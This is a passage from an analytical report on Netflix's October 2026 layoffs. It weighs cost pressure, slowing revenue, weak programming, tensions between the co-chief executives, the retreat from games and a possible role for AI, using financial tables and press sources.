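The cuts also fit poorly with Netflix's stated priorities. Netflix said in January that it wanted a better product, then made some of its heaviest cuts in the product team. It blamed the advertising shortfall on features that took longer than expected to introduce. Product and engineering staff build those features, so cutting product and technology staff is an odd way to fix the delay. Netflix may have let go of people who maintained older features to make room for people who build advertising tools, but no public evidence shows that it did.

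The heavy cuts to human resources suggest that Netflix expected to hire less, since a company planning to hire hundreds of people for new projects would want to keep its recruiters. This evidence is weak, because HR teams also handle pay, training and complaints, and Netflix has not said which HR jobs it cut.

### How far growth has slowed

Netflix's year-over-year revenue growth slowed from 17.6% in late 2025 to 11.8% in the third quarter of 2026, its slowest rate in three years. The 2025 growth rates below come from TheWrap's *Netflix Q3 Revenue Climbs 17.2% to $11.5 Billion* and Manfredi's *Netflix Warns of Disappointing Q4 Revenue As Growth Questions Remain* (2026). The rate for the second quarter of 2026 comes from S&P Global (2026), and the others from Netflix's letters or EconoTimes' account of them. The last column is calculated from the growth rates and reported revenue.

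| Quarter | Revenue growth from a year earlier | Revenue added over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 17.2% | $1.7 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 17.6% | $1.8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16% | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 13.4% | $1.5 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 11.8% | $1.4 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 11.5% | $1.4 billion |

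The percentages slightly overstate the slowdown, because the same amount of new revenue is a smaller percentage of a larger business. Between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the growth rate fell by a third, while the year-over-year increase in dollars fell by about a quarter. Netflix expects that dollar increase to be at least as large in the fourth quarter as in the third.

Netflix had also expected the slowdown. Revenue grew 16% in 2025, and the company was already forecasting 12% to 14% for 2026. It describes this guidance as its "actual internal forecast", so its managers had presumably budgeted for slower growth. In July it forecast 12% growth for the third quarter, and the actual figure was slightly lower. Nothing in 2026 was as sudden as the loss of subscribers in 2022.

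Analysts were nonetheless pressing Netflix about growth months before the layoffs. In the first question on the July call, Steve Cahall of Wells Fargo asked why growth, excluding exchange-rate movements, was set to slow from 12% to 11% (transcript in Stock Alarm, 2026). Spence Neumann, the chief financial officer, began his answer by saying that Netflix did not manage the business from quarter to quarter.

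### The advertising shortfall

Investors hope advertising will provide new growth as subscriptions mature. In July, Netflix expected its advertising revenue to roughly double in 2026, from just over $1.5 billion to about $3 billion. In October it lowered the forecast to about $2.7 billion. That would still be growth of up to 80%, and the $300 million reduction is only 0.6% of the company's revenue. The lower forecast matters mainly because it casts doubt on whether advertising can take over from subscriptions as the source of growth.

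Advertising revenue had fallen short of analysts' expectations in the last quarter of 2025, according to Otto. S&P Global put it at $618 million in the second quarter of 2026, 7.2% below what analysts expected. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $2.5 billion, so the $3 billion target already depended on a strong second half.

Ross Benes of eMarketer, who had already warned that Netflix lacked another major source of revenue, found the lower advertising forecast concerning. He called the changes to Netflix's content strategy a worthwhile start but not enough to solve the problem, according to the Associated Press story *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (ABC News, 2026).

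### The pressure from investors

Netflix's shares had been falling for months before it cut any of these jobs. Estrada (2026) reported in *Netflix stock hits a 52-week low after earnings* that they hit their lowest price in a year after the July results. On October 2 they reached a new low of $67.06, about half their price a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.

The third-quarter results made things worse, even though profit beat expectations. Netflix forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, below the $13.5 billion analysts expected. ABC News reported that the shares fell 4.1% in after-hours trading, to $65.90. Manfredi put the fall at over 5% and Stout at around 7%, probably because each checked the price at a different time. Even a 4.1% fall cut the company's market value by more than $11 billion.

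John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told the Associated Press that investors were worried about soft engagement, slowing revenue growth, a weaker outlook for margins, and the recent changes among content executives. Of these, job cuts directly address only margins.

Belton and Benes were explaining why the shares had fallen and what was wrong with the business, and neither said that these worries caused the layoffs. It is reasonable to infer that a company under this much pressure would look for savings.

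Two other pieces of evidence bear more directly on motive. Sarandos said at the September conference that "we're not growing as fast as I want us to", then quickly added that the business was great and growing fine. The memo two weeks later included only the positive part of that message. Puck, which had correctly reported that layoffs were coming, linked them to stagnating streaming numbers and the fall in the share price, according to The A.V. Club. Puck's sources clearly knew about the plan, but it is less clear whether they also supplied the motive or Puck added it as background.

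The July fall in Netflix's share price also came early enough that it could have triggered the layoffs. The low of October 2 probably came too late, since Netflix would have needed weeks, perhaps months, to choose 1,000 people and prepare their exits. Lang suspected that Netflix also timed the announcement to please shareholders before the October results. If so, it did not work, since the shares barely moved on the day of the layoffs and fell after the results.

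Some analysts thought the market was too gloomy. Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings*, a note on the second quarter, judged the stock reasonably valued. Morningstar expected revenue growth to slow further over the coming years but stay at or above the mid-single digits, and profit to keep growing faster than revenue every year. Profit can grow faster than revenue only if costs grow more slowly, so even this fairly optimistic forecast depended on Netflix restraining its spending.

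### Why the jump in profit is misleading

Netflix's third-quarter profit growth is weaker evidence against cost pressure than it seems, because the same quarter a year earlier was unusually bad. Operating profit rose 37% to $4.46 billion, and the operating margin rose from 28.2% to 34.6%. In the earlier quarter, a $619 million charge over a dispute with the Brazilian tax authorities had cut operating profit to $3.25 billion (investingLive, 2025).

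Adding the charge back gives an operating profit of about $3.87 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Operating profit has risen about 15% since then, less than half the headline figure. The adjusted margin for that quarter was 33.6%, so the margin has risen by one percentage point instead of more than six. The charge also lowered year-earlier net profit, which makes the 44% rise reported by the Associated Press larger.

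The same tax charge distorts the full-year figures. Netflix's *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lowered the 2025 margin forecast from 30% to 29% because of the charge, and the final figure was 29.5%. The 31.5% target for 2026 is two points above that reported margin, but only 0.6 points above the margin of about 30.9% that Netflix would have had without the charge. In 2025 the margin rose by three points even with the charge included.

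This makes Belton's point about margins much stronger than it appears from the headline numbers. Netflix is very profitable, but excluding the tax charge, its margin has nearly stopped rising. Investors had wanted a higher margin since the start of the year. Otto reported in January that analysts expected a 2026 margin of 32.7%, 120 basis points above Netflix's target, and attributed the gap to higher spending on entertainment and the product.

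### How slower growth limits spending

Netflix says it aims to increase both its revenue and its margin. Because of the margin goal, slower revenue growth limits what it can spend, even though it has no shortage of cash. Suppose, for example, that Netflix wants its margin to rise by one point in 2027, from 31.5% to 32.5%.

If revenue grew 16%, as it did in 2025, it would reach about $59.3 billion. Netflix could then spend $40 billion, $5 billion more than in 2026, and still meet the target. If revenue grew 11%, it would reach $56.7 billion, and costs could rise by only $3.3 billion. The slower growth would leave about $1.7 billion less for new spending that year.

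In either case, Netflix could still spend billions more than the year before. But $3.3 billion has to cover pay rises, more expensive productions, sports rights, games and the advertising business, so something that would have been funded in 2025 no longer is. Peters and Sarandos could honestly describe this to staff as making focused choices, and an analyst could just as fairly call it cost pressure.

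Payroll was an obvious place to look for savings. Netflix increased its headcount by about 14% in 2025, when revenue was growing 16%. With revenue growing 11% or 12%, another year of hiring at that pace would have lowered the margin unless Netflix saved money elsewhere. Its other large expense is programming, which costs about $20 billion a year, according to Stout. Cutting programming would have been risky when investors were already complaining about a lack of hits.

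### What the layoffs cost and what they save

Netflix told shareholders that its headcount reductions would lower its operating margin by about 120 basis points in the fourth quarter. It expected revenue of $13.442 billion for the quarter, so the cost is about $161 million. That is about $161,000 per job if Netflix cut 1,000 jobs, or $168,000 if it cut 960.

That money presumably covers severance pay and related expenses, though Netflix has not published a breakdown. The full cost may be higher, because Netflix also saves some wages in the fourth quarter and has not said whether the 120 basis points is the cost before or after those savings.

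24/7 Wall St. appears to have been wrong when it wrote that Netflix had already absorbed the cost of the job cuts in its strong third-quarter margin. The third quarter ended on September 30, two weeks before the layoffs, and Netflix forecast that the effect would come in the fourth quarter.

The strong third quarter made the cost of the layoffs easier to absorb. In July, Netflix had forecast a margin of 33.2% for that quarter, and it achieved 34.6%. The difference is worth about $180 million, slightly more than the layoffs cost, so Netflix could pay for them and still keep its full-year target of 31.5%. Whether or not it planned this, Netflix will start 2027 with a smaller payroll and most or all of the expense already incurred.

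The annual savings depend on what the jobs cost, which Netflix has not disclosed. The table shows estimates for three assumed average yearly costs per job, each including salary, stock awards, benefits and payroll taxes. All three estimates are based on the assumption that Netflix cut exactly 1,000 jobs and does not refill them. The last column compares the savings with Netflix's forecast 2026 revenue of $51.1 billion.

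| Assumed yearly cost per job | Yearly savings | Time to recover $161 million | Increase in operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $200 million | 9.7 months | 39 basis points |
| $300,000 | $300 million | 6.4 months | 59 basis points |
| $400,000 | $400 million | 4.8 months | 78 basis points |

The middle assumption seems the most reasonable. Many of the people who lost their jobs worked in product and technology, where American companies pay very well, but the cuts also included junior staff and probably people in countries where pay is lower. The payback period starts when Netflix stops paying the staff, which may be some weeks after they lost access to their email. Under any of the three assumptions, Netflix recovers the cost of the layoffs within a year.

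Savings of $300 million come to less than 1% of Netflix's annual costs. In the third quarter alone, the company spent $4.8 billion, 16 times as much, buying back its own shares. Netflix did not need the money to pay its bills, and savings this small can't make up for a lasting slowdown in revenue.

The savings look much larger when compared with Netflix's margin. Cutting 1,000 jobs would raise the margin by 59 basis points, almost as much as the whole improvement Netflix was aiming for in 2026, excluding the Brazilian tax charge. That matters because investors worry that margins have stopped rising, and it is the best argument for the cost-pressure explanation. The argument depends on Netflix keeping the savings as profit, because the margin will not rise if it spends them all on live sports or advertising technology.

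AI could make such savings easier to find by letting fewer people do the same work, but the cost calculation is the same whatever made the jobs dispensable.

### How to tell a shift of resources from cost cutting

Netflix's forecast for 2027 will be the first good test, and it should arrive in January if the company follows its usual calendar. Without the cost of the layoffs, the 2026 margin would be about 31.8%. If Netflix kept the savings and nothing else changed, the margin would rise to about 32.4% in 2027 under the middle assumption. A target well above that would suggest that Netflix was mainly trying to raise its profits, while one close to 31.8% would suggest that it was spending the money elsewhere. Programming costs and exchange rates could easily move the margin by more than half a point in either direction, so Netflix's explanation of its target will also matter.

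Headcount will take longer to interpret. The annual report due in early 2027 should give the number of full-time employees at the end of 2026. A figure near 15,000 would mostly reflect the layoffs, since Netflix will have had only eleven weeks to hire for its new priorities. The end-of-2027 figure will be more useful. If headcount is back at 16,000 by then, with many more people working on advertising, live events and games, Netflix's explanation will look right.

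Even if headcount recovers, Netflix could still cut costs by advertising the same jobs again in countries where salaries are lower. Its job advertisements should show whether it is hiring for new kinds of work or refilling old positions at lower pay, and they will appear long before the annual figures.

A low headcount would not prove that Netflix was cutting costs, because it could lay off engineers and lawyers and spend their salaries on sports rights, which need few extra staff. Total spending would then keep rising and the margin would hardly change. Netflix reports technology and development costs separately from marketing and administration, so its accounts can show which kinds of spending grew. If all those costs grow much more slowly than revenue in 2027 while programming takes a larger share of the budget, Netflix will have moved money from staff to programming. If programming spending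 also slows and the margin jumps, the savings will have gone to profit.

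## Weak programming and disputes inside the company

Netflix had a poor year for new hits in 2026, and some people who follow the company think the October changes were a response to that. This theory explains the removal of the content chief fairly well, but is much weaker at explaining why most of the people who lost their jobs worked in product, technology, legal and human resources. The Los Angeles Times later described friction between the company's entertainment and technology sides, both of which were affected by the changes.

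### The evidence for a shortage of hits

The Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, published within a day of the layoffs, gives the fullest list of Netflix's weaknesses. It says recent shows had lost viewers in their second seasons and the company's Emmy wins had fallen to a ten-year low.

Both points have limits. The article gives no titles or audience figures for the second seasons. Few people start a series at its second season, so some decline is normal. The decline would matter more if Netflix's shows were losing more viewers than they used to. Emmy wins reflect the taste of people who work in television, and one big show taking a year off can change the count.

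Apptopia, a firm that tracks mobile app use, found that the share of US subscribers who did not open the Netflix app rose 16.6% in the third quarter from a year earlier. That is presumably a relative increase, for example from 10% of subscribers to about 11.7%. Time spent in the app had fallen for two straight quarters, to 73 minutes a day, but was still higher than a year earlier. Apptopia probably measures use on phones and tablets better than on televisions, where many people do most of their watching.

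In a research note shortly before the layoffs, the media analyst Craig Huber said he was concerned about a "lack of breakout content or major hits", both in absolute terms and compared with earlier years, because Netflix needs hits to attract and keep subscribers.

Netflix had some successes in 2026. In July, it told shareholders that the animated film *Swapped* had 137 million views, which the company calculates by dividing hours watched by running time. Its biggest new series of the year, *I Will Find You*, had 87 million. But the 2026 slate came after *KPop Demon Hunters*, the 2025 film that became the first Netflix title to spend more than 52 consecutive weeks in the global top ten. Almost any slate would have struggled in Huber's comparison with earlier years.

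### Why investors worry while total hours rise

Netflix's members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, 2% more than a year earlier. That growth was slightly faster than the 1.5% in 2025, even though the Winter Olympics and the soccer World Cup competed for viewers. Netflix called its engagement healthy.

The number of members grew much faster than the hours. Netflix had about 302 million members at the end of 2024 (Liedtke, 2025, *Netflix falls 6% as it snaps 6-quarter streak*) and 335.7 million by the middle of 2026 (S&P Global). That is an 11% increase in 18 months, so the average member must be watching less. Dividing 97 billion hours by six months and roughly 330 million members gives 49 hours a month per member. Stout cites the same figure from the investment bank Jefferies, which estimates that the average was 66 hours in the first half of 2023.

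Netflix's crackdown on password sharing probably caused part of the three-year fall of a quarter in viewing per account. Suppose two households share an account and each watches 40 hours a month, so the account shows 80 hours. If the second household buys its own subscription, the average drops to 40 hours per account, although nobody is watching less. Nobody outside Netflix can say how much of the decline the crackdown caused.

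Counting total hours also gives every hour of viewing equal value, which Netflix's managers say is wrong. Peters told the technology newsletter Stratechery that some hours of television are transformational and others hardly matter, and that Netflix had made incremental progress in measuring the difference. His interviewer suggested much of Netflix's value lay in having enough material to fill many hours. If so, a shortage of hits might take a long time to show up in the total.

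Live programming illustrates the difference, because it looks like a waste of money if judged only by viewing hours but a good investment if judged by new subscribers. Netflix expected it to take just over 5% of content spending in 2026 and supply only about 1% of viewing hours. On a budget of $20 billion, that is around 50 cents for each hour watched, compared with 10 cents for everything else. Yet live events produced six of Netflix's ten best days for new sign-ups in the previous five years.

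Viewing hours also complicate the complaint about Netflix's own shows. Netflix reported that viewing of its branded originals rose 9% in the second half of 2025, while total viewing rose 2%. Unless originals made up less than a quarter of viewing, people were watching less of everything else. That suggests the problem was at least as much with licensed programs, which Netflix buys from other companies, as with the work of its own commissioners. Netflix's plan to license more programming would fit that reading.

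Netflix has made these questions harder to answer. From 2027 it will publish its viewing report once a year instead of twice, which it says will keep attention on revenue and operating profit. Huber called the change a "bad sign", and Morningstar thought it was the biggest reason the shares fell after the July results. Netflix had also said that its internal measure of engagement quality reached a record in the first quarter of 2026, but it doesn't publish that measure, so outsiders can't check the claim.

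Eric Clark, a portfolio manager at Accuvest Global Advisors, told Fortune (2026) in July that he expected engagement to rise again in the fall. Netflix's next viewing report, due in the first quarter of 2027, should show whether it did.

### The change from Bajaria to Rice

Bajaria had worked at Netflix since 2016 and had run its programming since early 2023. *Netflix Chief Content Officer Bela Bajaria Out* (Fuster, 2026) credited her leadership with hits including *Bridgerton* and *Squid Game*, and with partnerships with the National Football League (NFL) and the wrestling company WWE. In his statement on her departure, Sarandos praised her for the expansion into unscripted shows and live sports and did not mention a slump.

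Her successor, Peter Rice, is a former Fox and Disney executive who once ran the film company Fox Searchlight. Fuster (2026), in *Bajaria Out, Rice In*, interpreted his appointment as a return to basics after Netflix had spent a couple of years concentrating on sports and live events. Rice's background makes that interpretation reasonable, but Sarandos had said only weeks earlier that live sports would help attract customers, and Netflix has not announced plans to cut back on them.

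On the October 20 call with analysts, Sarandos gave his own reasons for choosing Peter Rice. Fuster (2026) reports in *Ted Sarandos Explains Why He Chose Peter Rice* that he emphasized Rice's relationships with writers, actors and directors, who can choose where to work. Stout reports that Sarandos also called Rice a "quality and volume operator". Sarandos said of the programming, "I know that we could do better", and said there was an opportunity to take it "to the next level, especially in the U.S."

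Those remarks are the closest Netflix has come to accepting the criticism of its programming. But Sarandos also told investors that the strategy did not need a fundamental change and that Netflix needed more American hits that could succeed abroad, according to the Taiwanese business news service 商傳媒 in *Netflix高層震盪與裁員千人 科技與好萊塢文化衝突加劇* (2026). He did not give weak programming as the reason for the 1,000 job cuts. In that day's shareholder letter, Netflix addressed the layoffs but did not explain the change of content chief.

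Netflix has since hired the former Warner Bros. film chiefs, Pamela Abdy and Michael De Luca. Sarandos said in December that Netflix wanted them for their taste and relationships with creators, according to Inquisitr's *Ted Sarandos says Netflix 'can't just write the biggest check' for talent* (2026). Their arrival makes it more likely that Dan Lin's exit, like Bajaria's, was a change of leadership rather than a job cut.

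### The claim that the layoffs were a distraction

One unnamed insider gave Goldberg a much more cynical explanation before the news about Bajaria broke, saying that Netflix had no hits "and the layoffs are to distract from that". Goldberg does not describe the insider's job, so readers can't tell whether this person knew how Netflix had made the decision or was guessing.

The same person predicted that the third quarter would probably be Netflix's worst in five years. Revenue growth that quarter was the slowest in three years, but Netflix was far more profitable than in 2022, when it was losing subscribers. The insider may have meant the worst quarter for programming, which would be harder to check.

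The layoffs would also have been an expensive and badly designed distraction, at around $161 million. Netflix dismissed well-known film and television executives six days before its results, which prompted reporters to write about its lack of hits. Netflix may well have chosen the date with the results in mind, but that would explain only the timing of the announcement, not the decision to cut 1,000 jobs.

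### The dispute between the entertainment and technology sides

On October 26, the day Rice started work, the Los Angeles Times reported on a culture clash inside Netflix. According to Mullick's summary, former employees and industry sources told the newspaper that having two chief executives had sometimes led to conflicting priorities and slow decisions. The disagreements had reportedly grown since Reed Hastings stepped back in 2023 and left Sarandos and Peters in charge.

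The table lists four of the reported disputes. The details about the NFL and about each executive's position on TF1, a French broadcaster, come from 商傳媒's summary.

| Subject | Reported disagreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Peters championed them, but he and Sarandos disagreed over how much attention and money they deserved | Netflix closed two game studios in August 2026 |
| Promotion of shows | Marketing and product staff disagreed over how to present programs to subscribers | Marketing gained more control over trailers and thumbnails under Sarandos |
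| Live sports | Netflix reportedly did not consult the technology team before deciding to stream NFL games on Christmas Day 2024 | Netflix went ahead, and later expanded its NFL agreement |
| TF1 | Peters supported bringing its channels to Netflix in France, and Sarandos at first opposed the idea | The partnership launched in June 2026 |

Neither side won every argument. Peters got the TF1 deal, which Netflix said in July had started well. Sarandos's marketing staff gained influence over promotion, and the games business shrank.

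Netflix declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times. A person close to the company disputed that there was a cultural divide, saying that the two chief executives bring complementary perspectives and make decisions together. This person is also anonymous and presumably wanted to defend the company, and some former employees may have had grievances. The two executives could have argued for months about a French broadcaster and still made the final decision together, so both descriptions could be accurate.

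The research firm Equilar found joint chief executives at about 1% of the 3,000 largest listed American companies. Henning Piezunka, a management professor at Wharton, told the newspaper that dividing responsibilities between two leaders can improve decisions. Other management experts said the arrangement works best when the division is clear. At Netflix the division is least clear for the subjects in the table. Trailers advertise the programming but appear inside the product, and a live football game is both a show and an engineering problem. Some friction over these subjects would be normal even if Sarandos and Peters got on well.

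The A.V. Club's opinion piece *Netflix broke itself breaking Hollywood* (2026) blames Netflix's years of treating data as the supreme judge of taste. According to Фильм Про's *Тед Сарандос столкнулся с внутренней оппозицией в Netflix* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the trade site Deadline, a group of former executives and one current one had nearly the opposite complaint. They thought Sarandos had moved too far toward prestige programming and made Netflix just another Hollywood studio. They were also unhappy about the share price but had taken no open action against him.

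### How well this explains the layoffs

A shortage of hits is a plausible reason to replace the people who choose the programs. Bajaria, Lin, Belgrad and the television executives all had some responsibility for the slate, and Sarandos admitted it could be better. This explanation is less certain for the lower-ranking staff, because Netflix has not said why it chose them, and a manager in animation may have had little power over which series became hits.

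The explanation fits the other departments poorly, because lawyers, recruiters and engineers do not commission television shows. Weak programming could still have led to their dismissal indirectly, if it slowed revenue growth and Netflix then looked for savings. But the immediate reason would then have been pressure to cut costs.

The disputes between the two sides could explain more of the product cuts. The product division's creative studio may have had less to do once marketing gained more control over trailers, but there is no direct evidence that this happened in October. Peters also signed the memo, and Sarandos's side lost many senior people that week, which would be odd if the layoffs were a victory for the entertainment side. None of the four disputes involves legal or human resources.

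商傳媒 wrote that the culture clash may have led to the 1,000 dismissals. Mullick's longer summary of the same report more cautiously describes the layoffs and the disputes as parts of a difficult period for Netflix, without suggesting that the disputes led to the layoffs.

### Whether the retreat from games cost product and technology jobs

Netflix began buying game studios in 2021, hoping that games would keep subscribers and give the company another source of growth, but the results were disappointing. In August 2026, Netflix announced that it would close Night School and Moonloot. It had already closed Boss Fight Entertainment. The Los Angeles Times reported concerns that games were distracting product and technology teams from other priorities, so some of the people those teams lost in October may have worked on games.

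Some of the people laid off in October may have worked on games. A games business needs engineers, designers and testers outside its studios, and Netflix would need fewer of them if it planned to release fewer games. But no published list of those laid off includes anyone from the games business, and no reporter has said how many product or technology staff worked on it.

The studio closures probably account for few, if any, of the 1,000 jobs, because Netflix announced them two months before the October memo. The 59 Los Angeles job cuts listed on LayoffTracker could have come from the studios, since the notice is dated August. Even if they did, they would equal only 6% of the October total, and Netflix probably counted them separately.

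Netflix has also only partly retreated from games. In July it told shareholders that its two most successful TV launches of cloud games had come in June, and that the number of daily players on its children's games app had tripled since April. Cloud games run on remote servers and stream to the screen much as a film does, so they depend on the kind of engineers Netflix employs in product and technology, whom it could still need after closing a game studio.

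If the October cuts included several dozen game designers and testers, that would show the retreat from games played a part. For the retreat to be a major cause of the product and technology job losses, several hundred of the people cut would have to come from the games business, and nothing published so far suggests a number that large.

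## Whether AI played a part

Netflix has not said that AI played a part in the October 2026 layoffs, and the insiders and analysts cited in the press gave other explanations. AI may still have contributed. Many of the lost jobs were in software, legal and personnel work, much of which AI can now do or speed up, and Netflix spent the year adding AI to its app, productions and advertising business. But this argument is an inference from the kinds of jobs lost, and there is no direct evidence that AI influenced which jobs Netflix cut.

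### Who has linked the cuts to AI

Associated Press' *Netflix is laying off 6 per cent of its workforce* (2026), CBS News and Sunil all quote the memo, and none of the quoted passages mentions AI. The closest hint is a promise to invest in ways that "improve our service and further drive growth and innovation". In July, Netflix told shareholders that it wanted to use technology to improve its service and its business, and most of its examples involved AI. AI may therefore be one of the memo's "high-impact areas". If so, some of the savings may have gone to AI, but that would not mean AI was doing the work of the people who left.

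Netflix's October 20 statement to shareholders about the staffing changes was no more specific.

Analysts focused on revenue. In a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, Ross Benes pointed to Netflix's lack of another major source of revenue. The commentator Douglas Montgomery argued in The Straits Times' *Netflunks* (2026) that Amazon, Apple and Disney have other large businesses to rely on when entertainment has a bad year, while Netflix has to keep finding new sources of growth. *Netflunks* presents the layoffs as a way to free up money for those new sources.

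Insiders gave reporters other reasons. Goldberg's source blamed a lack of hits, and the former employees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described slow decisions and disputes between the entertainment and technology sides. But these accounts are a poor guide to what happened in engineering. All eight laid-off people named in the trade press worked in film, television or animation. A software engineer would be much better placed to notice that AI had taken over a colleague's work, and no engineer's account of the October cuts has become public.

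Hardart (2026), a professor at New York University's business school, wrote in *The Netflix layoffs reveal what corporate America is getting wrong* that AI "threatens to fundamentally reshape employment". He was arguing that companies should treat departing staff with more dignity, and that this matters more when millions of workers are anxious about their skills. He did not say that AI had caused the cuts at Netflix.

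Netflix's silence about AI and the layoffs is mild evidence that AI did not play a large part. Investors were worried about Netflix's margins, and a claim that AI let the company run with fewer people might have pleased them. Several other companies made that claim about their own layoffs in 2026, and Netflix was willing to tell shareholders that AI made production cheaper. The evidence is only mild because Netflix might also have had reasons to keep quiet. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over how studios could use AI, and Netflix needs both groups.

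A mass-layoff notice in New York State could give a clearer answer, because the state asks employers that file one whether AI or other automation contributed to the job losses. Netflix has an office in New York, but it may not have cut enough jobs there to have to file.

### Why the pattern of cuts suggests AI

The best argument that AI played a part is that the layoffs most affected product, technology, legal and human resources, where much of the work has high AI exposure. AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that current AI systems could do or speed up. These systems can write and test code, draft designs, compare contracts, summarize job applications and answer employees' questions about their benefits. High exposure does not show that AI has replaced anyone, because a person may still need to check the work, or may use the time saved to do more of it.

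A small productivity gain from AI would have been enough to make 1,000 jobs unnecessary. If Netflix went from 16,000 employees to 15,000 and the workload stayed the same, each remaining employee would have to do 6.7% more. Even if the product division lost 10% of its 6,000 people, the rest would have to do only about 11% more. Gains of that size are plausible for programmers who use AI well.

The timing is also consistent with AI having played a part. Netflix added 2,000 people in 2025 and cut about 1,000 jobs in October 2026. AI systems became much better at long software tasks in between, so a company could reasonably have hired engineers in 2025 and found a year later that it needed fewer of them. But revenue growth slowed over the same period, and that would also have led Netflix to switch from hiring to cutting.

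The list of teams is also weak evidence that AI drove the layoffs. Finance, marketing and customer service are often cited as highly exposed to AI, but the memo does not list any of them among the hardest-hit teams. They may have lost people too, since Netflix cut publicity staff and the layoffs affected every department. Still, if Netflix had chosen jobs mainly by how much of the work AI could do, it is hard to see why it would have concentrated on legal staff and not on finance.

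The company also let go of people whose work has little to do with what AI does well. Executives such as Doug Belgrad, a vice president in film, and Carolina Garcia, in television, judge scripts, negotiate and maintain relationships with writers and producers. AI can summarize a script for them, but a well-known director is unlikely to choose Netflix because of its software. Something other than AI must explain those dismissals, and it may explain part of the other cuts too.

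### What Netflix was using AI for

In July 2026, Netflix told shareholders that it was using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to recommend titles and work out what subscribers like. It said it was also adding voice search and search that understands ordinary sentences, so someone could ask for a short, funny film about a wedding instead of typing a title.

About 300 Netflix titles had used generative AI in 2026, mostly in post-production, the editing and effects work after filming. Netflix said the tools delivered better work faster and more cheaply than traditional methods, and that some productions would have had to leave out important shots without them. Its examples included larger crowds and historical battles in *Glory* (India), *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* (Brazil) and *The American Experiment* (United States).

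That month, Fortune reported that Netflix had used AI to make 17 minutes of a documentary "twice as fast and at half the cost". Seventeen minutes is about a fifth of a 90-minute film. Netflix presumably estimated what the footage would have cost by traditional methods, since a studio has no reason to make it twice. It probably chose a case that went well, so the saving may not be typical of the other titles.

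The third area was advertising, where Netflix expanded its AI tools in the second quarter for planning, managing and improving campaigns, making advertisements, and reporting results. It was also letting advertisers use automated systems to buy space in live programs and on the screen shown when a viewer pauses. Netflix said this reduced the manual work that had kept smaller advertisers away.

Netflix told shareholders much less about AI in its own offices. In its July account, it did not say how many of its engineers used AI to write software or how much time this saved them, and it did not mention legal or human resources.

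| Use of AI | Whose work it mainly changes | Connection with the October cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Search and recommendations | Product and engineering staff | Possible, but new features also need people to build them |
| Visual effects and other post-production | Production crews and outside effects companies | Very weak |
| Advertising tools | Advertisers, agencies and Netflix's advertising staff | Weak, because advertising sales was not among the hardest-hit teams |
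| Writing and testing software | Engineers | Potentially strong, but Netflix gave no figures |
| Legal and personnel work | Lawyers, recruiters and other HR staff | Potentially strong, but Netflix described no such use |

The uses that Netflix described in most detail therefore explain the least about the layoffs. Cheaper battle scenes do not reduce the number of employment lawyers or recruiters a company needs. Outside companies also do much of the effects work, and their employees do not count toward Netflix's headcount. If AI has eliminated jobs in post-production, most of those losses would be at other companies.

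If Netflix expected AI to make its programs much cheaper, it could have had less need to save money by laying off lawyers. It spends about $20 billion a year on programming, so a 1% saving would be worth about $200 million a year, as much as cutting 1,000 jobs that cost an average of $200,000 each.

The product division's creative studio is a partial exception, because generative AI can now quickly produce many versions of a trailer or promotional image. If the October cuts included many of the studio's designers and editors, AI would be a plausible cause. But the marketing department's greater control over trailers could have led to the same layoffs without any AI.

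### Whether AI was doing the work of those dismissed

AI could have led to the layoffs by doing employees' work, by making managers expect that it soon would, or by taking up money that had paid for salaries. Most people mean the first when they say that AI took someone's job, and it should be the easiest to detect from inside a company. If this happened at Netflix, the company would have introduced an AI system before October, and the teams using it would have been producing the same work in fewer hours. Those teams would then have lost more people than similar teams that did not use it, and the work of the employees who left would have continued without them.

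Netflix has published nothing of this kind. The delay to its new advertising features is weak evidence against the AI explanation. If AI had made the engineers so productive that the company no longer needed hundreds of them, an important engineering project would be less likely to run late. But a project can also be late for reasons that faster programming does not solve, such as long tests or advertisers who are slow to adopt a new system.

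The effect of higher productivity on jobs depends largely on whether Netflix had a fixed amount of work to do. If a team of 100 engineers becomes 10% more productive, the company can let about nine of them go and get the same features as before, or keep all 100 and get 10% more features. TheWrap reported in February that Netflix planned to keep expanding its product in 2026, with additions such as live voting, so it still had ideas for new features. But a feature is only worth building if it brings in or keeps enough subscribers to pay for itself, and Netflix may have decided that many of its lowest-priority ideas would not.

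The February layoffs in the product division are also weak evidence that AI played a part. AI can do a fair amount of the administrative work that Mediaweek named among the main targets, but the division's new boss is a simpler explanation for such a small cut.

It is hard to tell whether AI played a part in the legal and human resources cuts because nobody has published how many people left, what they did or which software the teams used. An AI system that reviews contracts could have replaced several lawyers, or Netflix could have needed fewer lawyers because its attempt to buy Warner Bros. had ended in February. The memo's list of teams is consistent with either explanation.

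### Whether Netflix cut jobs because it expected AI to do more

Managers can also lay people off before AI is ready to do their work. They may expect it to be good enough in six months, or think that a company in the age of AI ought to be smaller. Evidence of this would appear in plans and budgets, such as a headcount target based on expected productivity gains, or a rule that managers must show that AI cannot do a job before hiring for it. If the expectation proved wrong, Netflix would later have to hire people for the same work or pay outside firms to do it.

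None of those traces is public. Goldberg's report that department heads had to identify expendable employees is consistent with such a plan, but department heads get the same instruction in ordinary cost-cutting. If Netflix cut human resources staff because it expected to hire fewer people, AI could explain that expectation, but so could slower revenue growth alone.

At the town-hall meeting after the layoffs, Peters told staff that job cuts were over for the time being. If he expected AI to take over more of the company's work every few months, he had some reason to avoid saying that. But the promise was vague, and almost any chief executive would want to reassure the remaining employees.

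A better objection to this explanation is that a company that expects its need for staff to fall gradually can stop replacing people who leave. If 8% of Netflix's 16,000 employees, or 1,280 people, leave in a normal year, the company could have eliminated 1,000 jobs in a little over nine months without laying anyone off. It would also have avoided most of the fourth-quarter charge of roughly $161 million. By waiting, Netflix could have found out what the AI systems could do before it lost people who knew how its own systems worked.

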